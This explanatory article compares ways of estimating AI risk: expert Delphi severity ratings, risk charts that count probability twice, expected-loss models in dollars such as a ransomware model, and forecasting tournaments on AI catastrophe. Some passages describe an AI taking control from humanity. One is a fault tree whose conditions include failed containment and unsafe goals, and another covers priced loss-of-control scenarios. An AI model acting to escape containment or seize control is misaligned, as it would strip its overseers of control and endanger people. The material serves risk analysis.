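If a risk could cause several types of harm, participants had to use the highest level that any of them reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore be catastrophic. Each extra area gives a risk another way to reach the top level, so the probability of crossing at least one of ten thresholds is usually higher than the probability of crossing the most likely one, and can't be lower. When the panel gives a risk a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, that 20% covers any outcome that the experts considered catastrophic in any area, not just a million deaths. The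 rubric treats these outcomes as equally severe.

### What the panel expected by 2030

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
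|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm that AI systems could cause through skills such as deception, weapons design and copying themselves, whether by misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

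Because of such overlaps, the 18 risks can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% each would give

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

but if the same few events lay behind all of them, the overall chance might be little higher than that of the largest single risk. The panel didn't estimate this joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from their results that a catastrophe is likely.

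With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Three of those five are in the table, and the others are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The probability of catastrophe from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

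The largest falls were among the risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, that experts may think work on them has begun, or that a high number has more room to fall. They can't tell which. Room to fall is probably not the whole explanation, since the probability for competitive dynamics started lower than that for dangerous capabilities and still fell by a larger share, about 58% against 44%. But the intervals are so wide that the difference may not mean much.

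It's also unclear how much of the fall reflects views about policy. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that a budget or a list of policies would anchor people on details that even experts couldn't interpret. One expert might therefore have imagined licensing for AI developers and another a few voluntary audits. The same people also answered for both scenarios, so most would naturally enter a somewhat lower number the second time. One participant noticed that they had lowered an estimate by about 5 points and wondered how much of the change came from a liking for round numbers. The study is reasonable evidence that experts expect modest efforts to help, but it's a poor guide to how much any particular policy would achieve.

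### Equal means with different chances of catastrophe

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but their catastrophic probabilities differ by 4.9 percentage points. To have the same mean, competitive dynamics must have more probability somewhere in the middle of the scale. The following distributions show one way this could happen. Only the means and the catastrophic probabilities are real, and the other numbers are invented.

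| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5.5% | 13% | 30% | 30% | 21.5% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | 5.5% | 13% | 25.1% | 39.8% | 16.6% | 3.49 |

Between the first row and the second, 4.9 points move down from "catastrophic" to "severe" and 4.9 move up from "substantial" to "severe". The mean severity doesn't change because each step on the scale counts as one, but in dollars, as in deaths, the steps are very unequal. The smallest catastrophic loss is $100 billion and the largest severe one is $10 billion, so the downward move reduces the expected loss by at least 0.049 × $90 billion ≈ $4.4 billion. The upward move increases it by at most 0.049 × $10 billion ≈ $0.5 billion. On these figures, the second distribution is much better than the first.

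The difference between the two risks may not be real, since their intervals overlap and partly different groups of experts rated them. But the means of the top five risks differ by at most 0.05, while their probabilities of a catastrophic outcome range from 12.8% to 21.5%. A government worried mainly about disasters would learn more from these probabilities than from the means.

The panel's averages also hide disagreement between experts. Governance failure averaged about 14% for catastrophic harm, but one participant gave it 40%. Another, rating discrimination, put 70% on "substantial", 30% on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". An average near 20% could come from a panel that broadly agrees, or from a few people who expect disaster and many who don't. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to put at the extremes, especially for risks without a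 historical record, such as misalignment. They set no threshold for consensus on severity, although they did for other questions in the study, so the experts' estimate of a catastrophe is an average of very different opinions.

### Counting probability twice

The project's website has a chart with a circle for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the horizontal axis is expected severity, which is the same mean as above, and the vertical axis is the probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. In its worked example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

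$$\text{expected severity} = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

$$\text{likelihood} = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50$$

According to MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, points further up and to the right are both more severe and more likely. Multiplying the two axes to get an importance score would be a mistake, because expected severity already includes likelihood. The project doesn't publish such a score, but people used to risk matrices might calculate one, especially since the chart's title contains a multiplication sign.

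This is easier to see if we write $T_k$ for the probability of harm at level $k$ or worse. Everyone gets at least 1 point, a risk gets a second point with probability $T_2$, a third with probability $T_3$, and so on. Expected severity is therefore

$$E = 1 + T_2 + T_3 + T_4 + T_5$$

In the example, this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55. The chart's vertical axis, $T_3$, is one of the terms in the sum. Multiplying the axes gives $E \times T_3$, in which the probability of substantial harm appears both as a factor and inside $E$.

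The error would systematically rank probable, moderate harms too high. Suppose that one risk has a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe, while another has a 40% chance of minor harm and a 60% chance of substantial harm. Both have an expected severity of 2.6. Multiplying by the likelihood of at least substantial harm gives 2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04 for the first and 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56 for the second. The second risk would get a score 50% higher, although it has no chance of causing more than 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and the first could well kill more than a million people. Planners who scored a fast takeoff and milder, more likely scenarios this way would make the same kind of mistake.

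Likelihood can be combined with severity if the severity score assumes that the harm occurs. For MIT FutureTech's example, the average level of harm, given that it's at least substantial, is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5}{0.50} = 3.5$$

Multiplying 3.5 by 0.50 gives 1.75, the top three levels' contribution to the 2.55, so the product counts each probability once. The product still depends on treating the steps between levels as equal. A chart with this conditional severity on one axis would separate rare disasters from frequent nuisances better than the current chart, where a higher $T_3$ moves a circle both up and to the right.

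Combining likelihood and severity in one answer also makes scenarios harder to compare. For example, a fast takeoff might have a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it happens, while the wide deployment of agents might have a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The unconditional probability of catastrophe is 5% for both, so an expert who reports only that figure has not said which scenario would be worse if it happened. Planners who need to know a scenario's impact should tell experts to assume that it occurs before asking them to divide the 100% among the severity levels.

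### How experts read the levels

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their rubric. Experts rating the same risk may have had different harms in mind, and they may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. The anchors at one level may also not be equally bad. They question whether permanent authoritarian rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at the same level. They use 10% only as a reference line, and say that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could also move a risk across the line, since the interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

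They had already made one such change. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion, but people testing the survey thought this was too low, and existing estimates put the annual damage from some risks above it. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" range at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One participant asked where to put losses in this gap. Under the original threshold, those losses would have counted as catastrophic, and more than 18 risks might have reached 10%.

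Experts also differed over which losses to add up. In several comments, one or more experts put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion spread over five years, and argued that cyberattacks involving AI, or scams, already cost more than this. On this reading, a catastrophe by 2030 is close to certain. The panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so most experts must have doubted those figures or been thinking of something else, perhaps a single enormous attack. The average therefore combines answers to different questions and doesn't answer either.

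The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. The rubric measures total harm, apparently worldwide, and some experts pointed out that harm from AI had already passed the lower levels. One gave minor harm zero probability even with mitigations, because chatbots had been implicated in suicides. Another noted that a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could cause more than $10,000 in losses, the limit for negligible harm. Experts who rule out the first two levels can distinguish risks only by using the top three. Their mean can't fall below 3, so a mean near 3.5 is less alarming than its position on a five-point scale suggests.

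These ambiguities weaken one of the project's main conclusions. MIT argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Saeri and colleagues support this claim with guidelines from US agencies that manage dams. The argument is strong if the 10% refers to a million deaths, but much weaker if it includes scams and lost wages that add up to $100 billion.

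The choice of panel probably raised the probabilities as well. Many participants volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and people who agree to take a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated the risks they specialise in, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

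As a check on the rubric, all 272 experts could name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, which broadly fits the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI, the risk closest to a gradual handover to agents, came eighth in this list and only 20th in mean severity. One possible reason is that the experts were now judging risks outside their own field. Another is that they cared about harms the rubric doesn't measure well, such as a slow loss of judgement and independence, which has no obvious death toll or financial cost.

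### Putting benefits on the same scale

Participants also complained that the rubric counts losses and ignores gains. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, which the rubric would rate as catastrophic even if almost everyone were better off. Another asked whether to compare an AI system's harm with zero harm or with the harm from whatever people would have used instead. A flawed medical test may lead to some deaths and still save more lives than the alternative. The study therefore measures severity rather than impact.

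AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers, uses a question that covers both. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

- extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
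- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, such as human extinction

Respondents assume that the technology arrives, so their answers describe its impact separately from its likelihood. The format also lets them express both optimism and serious concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that many researchers did so in the 2023 survey. Sixty-eight per cent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave a probability of at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) therefore held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave a probability of at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

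These answers are three years old and a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but they show why the whole distribution is useful. If the five outcomes were scored from 2 to −2 and averaged, as in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a researcher who is sure of a mildly good outcome would score 1. So would one who gives 75% to an extremely good outcome and 25% to an extremely bad one (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1). The first researcher has little reason to want AI development to slow down, but the second might well want it to stop until the danger is smaller.

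The question gives up a lot of precision in return. Its outcomes have no thresholds in deaths or dollars, and "in the long run" has no date, so nobody could check the answers in 2030. "On balance" also requires each respondent to weigh benefits against harms privately. A future in which AI cures most diseases and a million people die in a cyberwar might be on balance good to one researcher and on balance bad to another, even if they agree on everything that will happen. In the Delphi study, that future would count as catastrophic regardless of its benefits. A survey could avoid both problems by asking for two distributions, one over levels of harm and one over levels of benefit. But respondents would then have twice as many questions to answer, and the Delphi panel's form was already long.

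## Estimating losses in one unit and calculating an expected value

An analyst who estimates losses in dollars doesn't have to decide whether $50 billion is "severe" or "catastrophic". Dollars and deaths are ratio scales, so the analyst can calculate an expected loss and compare it with the cost of prevention. People who favour this approach argue that only such quantities allow a real comparison between scenarios, because a label like "severe" still depends on a guess about size, but the guess is unstated. They recommend an explicit model with wide ranges. If nobody knows whether a failure would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, the model should include the whole range.

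Vague labels also make promises hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether twelve AI companies' safety policies stated how much risk the company would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its policy used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Aviation has a much clearer standard. Under US rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours (cited in Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flying to reach that many hours.

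### Fault trees and conditional probabilities

The first task is to estimate how likely the scenario is, and analysts usually do this by breaking it into steps. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers have long used such trees for nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a future in which an AI system improves itself until it can take control from humanity, then uses its power to cause a catastrophe. Near the top of their tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

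1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone builds a "seed" AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. The developers fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

When every condition is necessary, the probability of the top event is a product in which each condition's probability assumes that the earlier ones hold:

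$$P = P(c_1) \times P(c_2 \mid c_1) \times \cdots \times P(c_6 \mid c_1, \ldots, c_5)$$

Assuming that the conditions are independent can change the result a great deal. Suppose an expert gives each of the six conditions a 50% chance when considering it alone. Multiplying these gives $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$. But a developer in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, so one failure makes the other more likely. If the first condition has a probability of 0.5 and each later one has 0.8 given the earlier ones, the product is $0.5 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.16$, about ten times as high.

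Other events in a tree occur if any one of several causes does. If two laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of building the seed AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They still thought the tree was useful because it showed which early events to watch for and where people could intervene. For example, reliable containment would prevent this catastrophe even if the AI had unsafe goals. They deliberately left "catastrophe" almost undefined, assuming only that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. So even with a probability for every condition, their tree would give the likelihood of a catastrophe but not its size.

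### A distribution for the loss

For the size, an analyst needs a distribution of possible losses. Take two invented scenarios. Widely used AI agents have a 30% chance of causing a failure that costs $10 billion, and a fast takeoff has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected losses are

$$0.30 \times \$10 \text{ billion} = \$3 \text{ billion} \qquad 0.01 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$10 \text{ billion}$$

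The takeoff has the larger expected loss, although it is 30 times less likely. But nobody could know its cost so precisely. Suppose the analyst treats $1 trillion as the median and is 90% sure that the loss would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion, a factor of ten either way. A common choice for such a range is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is $\sigma$, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so

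$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40 \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 2.7 \times \text{median}$$

The mean is higher than the median because a loss of ten times the median is $9 trillion above it, while a loss of a tenth of the median is only $0.9 trillion below it. Accounting for uncertainty raises the expected loss to 0.01 × $2.7 trillion ≈ $27 billion, nearly triple the earlier result, even though the analyst's median hasn't changed.

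The same assumptions also give the chance of exceeding any particular loss:

| | Failure of AI agents | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3 billion | $27 billion |
| Chance of losing at least $10 billion | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of losing at least $100 billion | 0 | 0.95% |
| Chance of losing at least $1 trillion | 0 | 0.5% |
| Chance of losing at least $10 trillion | 0 | 0.05% |

The rows below the first are points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. They show that the agents are the bigger concern for anyone who would be ruined by a $10 billion loss.

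Formulas are enough for this example, but most models have many uncertain inputs, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average loss across all runs estimates the expected loss, and the share of runs with losses above $1 trillion estimates the chance of losing more than that. In 100,000 runs of the takeoff example, about 1,000 would have a loss, and about 50 of those losses would exceed $10 trillion. Those 50 runs would account for about 40% of the expected loss. Some distributions with heavier tails have no finite mean.

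### Ransomware with and without AI

Cybercrime is a good test of the method because the losses are mostly financial and some data exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

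They published one model in full, without any effect from AI. The model covers gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
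| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To estimate the probability of success, they split the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' tactics from MITRE. Each step has a probability that assumes success in the previous one. Moving through the victim's network has 65%, for example, collecting the files 90%, and the final encryption 80%. Most of these steps look easy for the attacker, but the whole chain succeeds only 6.4% of the time. The annual loss is then

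$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million}$$

This is a loss to the victims. Society as a whole loses less, since the ransoms go to the gangs.

Murray and colleagues point out that they got the $102 million by multiplying the most likely values, not by running a simulation. The expected loss should be higher, because the ranges extend further above the most likely values than below them. For quantities like the number of gangs, they use a distribution called PERT, whose mean is $(a + 4m + b)/6$ for a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$. Treating the outer columns of the table as the minimum and maximum gives means of 13.5 gangs, 229 attempts and $0.92 million in damage. If the inputs are independent, the expected loss is then about $182 million, almost 80% more than the $102 million.

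They next asked how the inputs would change if the attackers had unrestricted access to AI systems of a given ability. They measured ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for the ransomware model above. The other eight models would have taken far more work than volunteers could do, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

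With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. None of the four inputs was the main cause in every scenario, so AI appeared to increase both the number and the quality of attacks. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. That change lowers a mean by itself, the reverse of the effect in the lognormal example, so it probably caused part of the fall.

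Human experts and Claude mostly agreed about probabilities, with an average difference within 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities, where Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware model, the experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total losses than Claude's did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The mean of the experts' distribution was above its middle half, so a few very high values strongly influenced the mean.

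The simulations produce a distribution that describes uncertainty about the expected annual loss, not the chance of losing a given amount. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims such as being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is different from a 90% chance of losing $1 billion in a year. If a takeoff has a 1% chance of costing exactly $1 trillion, an analyst can be certain that the expected loss is $10 billion, even though there is a 99% chance of losing nothing. Murray and colleagues accept that officials may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. They also think analysts should model extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating a mean.

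Analysts with less data can use coarser estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a workbook in which assessors identify hazards, trace the paths from each hazard to harm and record their reasoning. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the assessors choose bands that span orders of magnitude rather than exact figures. For likelihood, they multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that such misuse leads to harm. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Bands reflect how little anyone knows better than exact figures do, but they can't separate scenarios within the same band. If every band covers a factor of ten, two scenarios with the same likelihood and severity bands could differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

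### Prices for losing control of AI

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates the monetary cost of scenarios that are closer to a takeoff than cybercrime is. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 had an outcome concrete enough to price, including power cuts, engineered pandemics, a large war and human extinction. They found existing estimates of the same or a very similar event for six of these, and made their own back-of-the-envelope calculations for the rest. When a scenario's location was unclear, they assumed it happened in the United States.

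The prices run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with extinction at the top. To fit them on one chart, Stix and colleagues convert dollars to a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

They also mark a threshold of $1.4 billion, which gets a score of 62. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 scenarios are well above this threshold.

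The scores are useful for drawing a chart but would be misleading in an expected value. A $30 billion loss scores 71 and a $550 trillion loss scores 100, although the second is about 18,000 times as large. Multiplying the scores by probabilities would rank a 2% chance of the smaller loss (1.42) above a 1% chance of the larger one (1.00). In dollars, the expected losses are $0.6 billion and $5.5 trillion.

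The chart's two axes are severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both, because the scenarios contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately. They argue that worse and longer disasters both tend to cost more, as studies of blackouts and recessions suggest. This is reasonable, but it means every scenario lies on the diagonal, so the second axis adds no information.

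They give no likelihoods either, so their prices alone don't give expected losses. And 28 of the 40 scenarios dropped out because they were too vague to price, though some harms may remain hard to price however detailed the scenario is. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. Murray and colleagues likewise don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A gradual handover to AI agents could therefore be missing from both kinds of analysis. Leaving out a harm affects a ranking in the same way as pricing it at zero, even though the analyst never judged the harm to be small.

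### Guesses that other people can check

Many of the ransomware model's inputs are guesses. To estimate that there were ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started from an assumed total of about 700 groups and individuals that carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They then assumed that a third of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those went after companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software vulnerability. Sources disagreed about the share that steals and encrypts data. Some reported data theft in 83 to 96% of ransomware cases, although these may include attacks without encryption. Using 90% for this share instead of 40% would more than double the number of gangs and the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the comparisons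 could help people set priorities.

A model of a takeoff would have far less data behind it, and its result would depend heavily on how unsure the analyst was. If the analyst in the example above widened the range from a factor of ten either way to a factor of a hundred, the mean would rise from 2.7 times the median to about 50 times, and the expected loss would rise from $27 billion to about $500 billion. Two analysts could agree on the probability and the median and still get results that differ by a factor of 19, just because one was less sure. Wide ranges honestly reflect how little is known, but they can also move the most speculative scenario to the top of the list.

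Murray and colleagues reply that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree and then improve the estimates together. For example, they checked their own model by scaling up its ransoms, about $20 million a year for 100 criminals, to the roughly 3,000 people they believe are in the business. This gave $600 million, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. The check is only rough, and it covers the ransoms but not the much larger recovery costs.

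Readers can also find mistakes that they couldn't have found if the experts had just rated ransomware 4 out of 5. One of the calculations behind the 200 attempts a year starts from about 35 successful attacks per gang and assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, which gives 350 attempts. But the success rate in the model is 6.4%, which would give almost 550 attempts, more than the 95th percentile of 500.

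Analysts can also use later events to correct a model. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage stays flat, analysts know to look for an error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Checking predictions against later events works well for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but after a takeoff it might be too late to revise the model. Analysts could still test some of the steps in advance, such as how often containment fails in experiments or whether AI systems have begun to improve their successors without human help. These tests would improve the estimate of the takeoff's probability but do little to show whether the loss would be $100 billion or $10 trillion.

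## Fixing the outcome and forecasting only its probability

Forecasters can fix the size of a loss in advance so that they don't have to choose between, say, $100 billion and $10 trillion. They name an outcome, such as AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and estimate only its probability. Each estimate gives one point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Two people who give different probabilities are at least disagreeing about the same event.

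Supporters argue that fixing the outcome lets people check forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that experts often make predictions too vague to be proved wrong. They might warn that a country could soon face a currency crisis without defining a crisis or giving a date. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait. Harford points out that waiting isn't much use when the forecast is that everyone will die, since nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

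Shorter deadlines and smaller harms avoid part of this problem. Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks these might be evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the probability of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, such systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but nobody knows how well they do on other kinds of questions.

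### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and could earn money for persuading others.

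A "catastrophe" was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considers it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for outcomes caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
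|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Both rankings can be right, because the curves that plot each risk's probability against severity can cross. When participants divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so they didn't simply put the most probable catastrophe first.

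The low figures for AI partly reflect doubt that advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. For the experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, but the higher figures are closer to a measure of impact because they don't depend on how likely each person thought AGI was.

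Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support their existing beliefs because the outcome could not embarrass them for decades. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

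Even when the outcome is precisely defined, probability estimates can depend on how people are asked to express them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The examples shown with the question may have caused some of this difference. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. Even if they are, the two medians differed by a factor of 750,000, so a much smaller effect could still change experts' estimates substantially.

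### Checking the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by the time it was written. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

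One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the result $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result scores $(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95$, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84. Both scores are bad, but the experts' is clearly better.

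The same rule is almost useless for comparing the two groups' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030. The experts thought a catastrophe 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If there is none by then, the superforecasters' 0.01% will score 0.00000001 and the experts' 0.35% will score about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, so the question will have a definite answer that does very little to show which group was right.

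For deadlines after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other participants will say and score better when they are right. People with better scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so better scores may not mean better forecasting in general.

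The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. This weakens the case for using accuracy on smaller, short-term questions to decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust, although many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) takes this objection further, arguing that estimates of extinction from AI don't come from any validated method and that a government can't justify costly restrictions with numbers nobody can explain. Fixing the outcome makes a forecast clearer but doesn't provide the missing evidence. The essay criticizes only forecasts of existential risk, and one of its writers advises the institute's newer panel, where most questions concern smaller or nearer events.

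### The 2026 panel

That newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For one question, participants estimated the probability that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

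If an event of this size happened, it would separate the groups' scores, with the superforecasters' 70% scoring 0.09 and the public's 35% scoring 0.42. It could also happen fairly soon. Experts and superforecasters gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2035, and a 25% chance by 2031, if it happens at all.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

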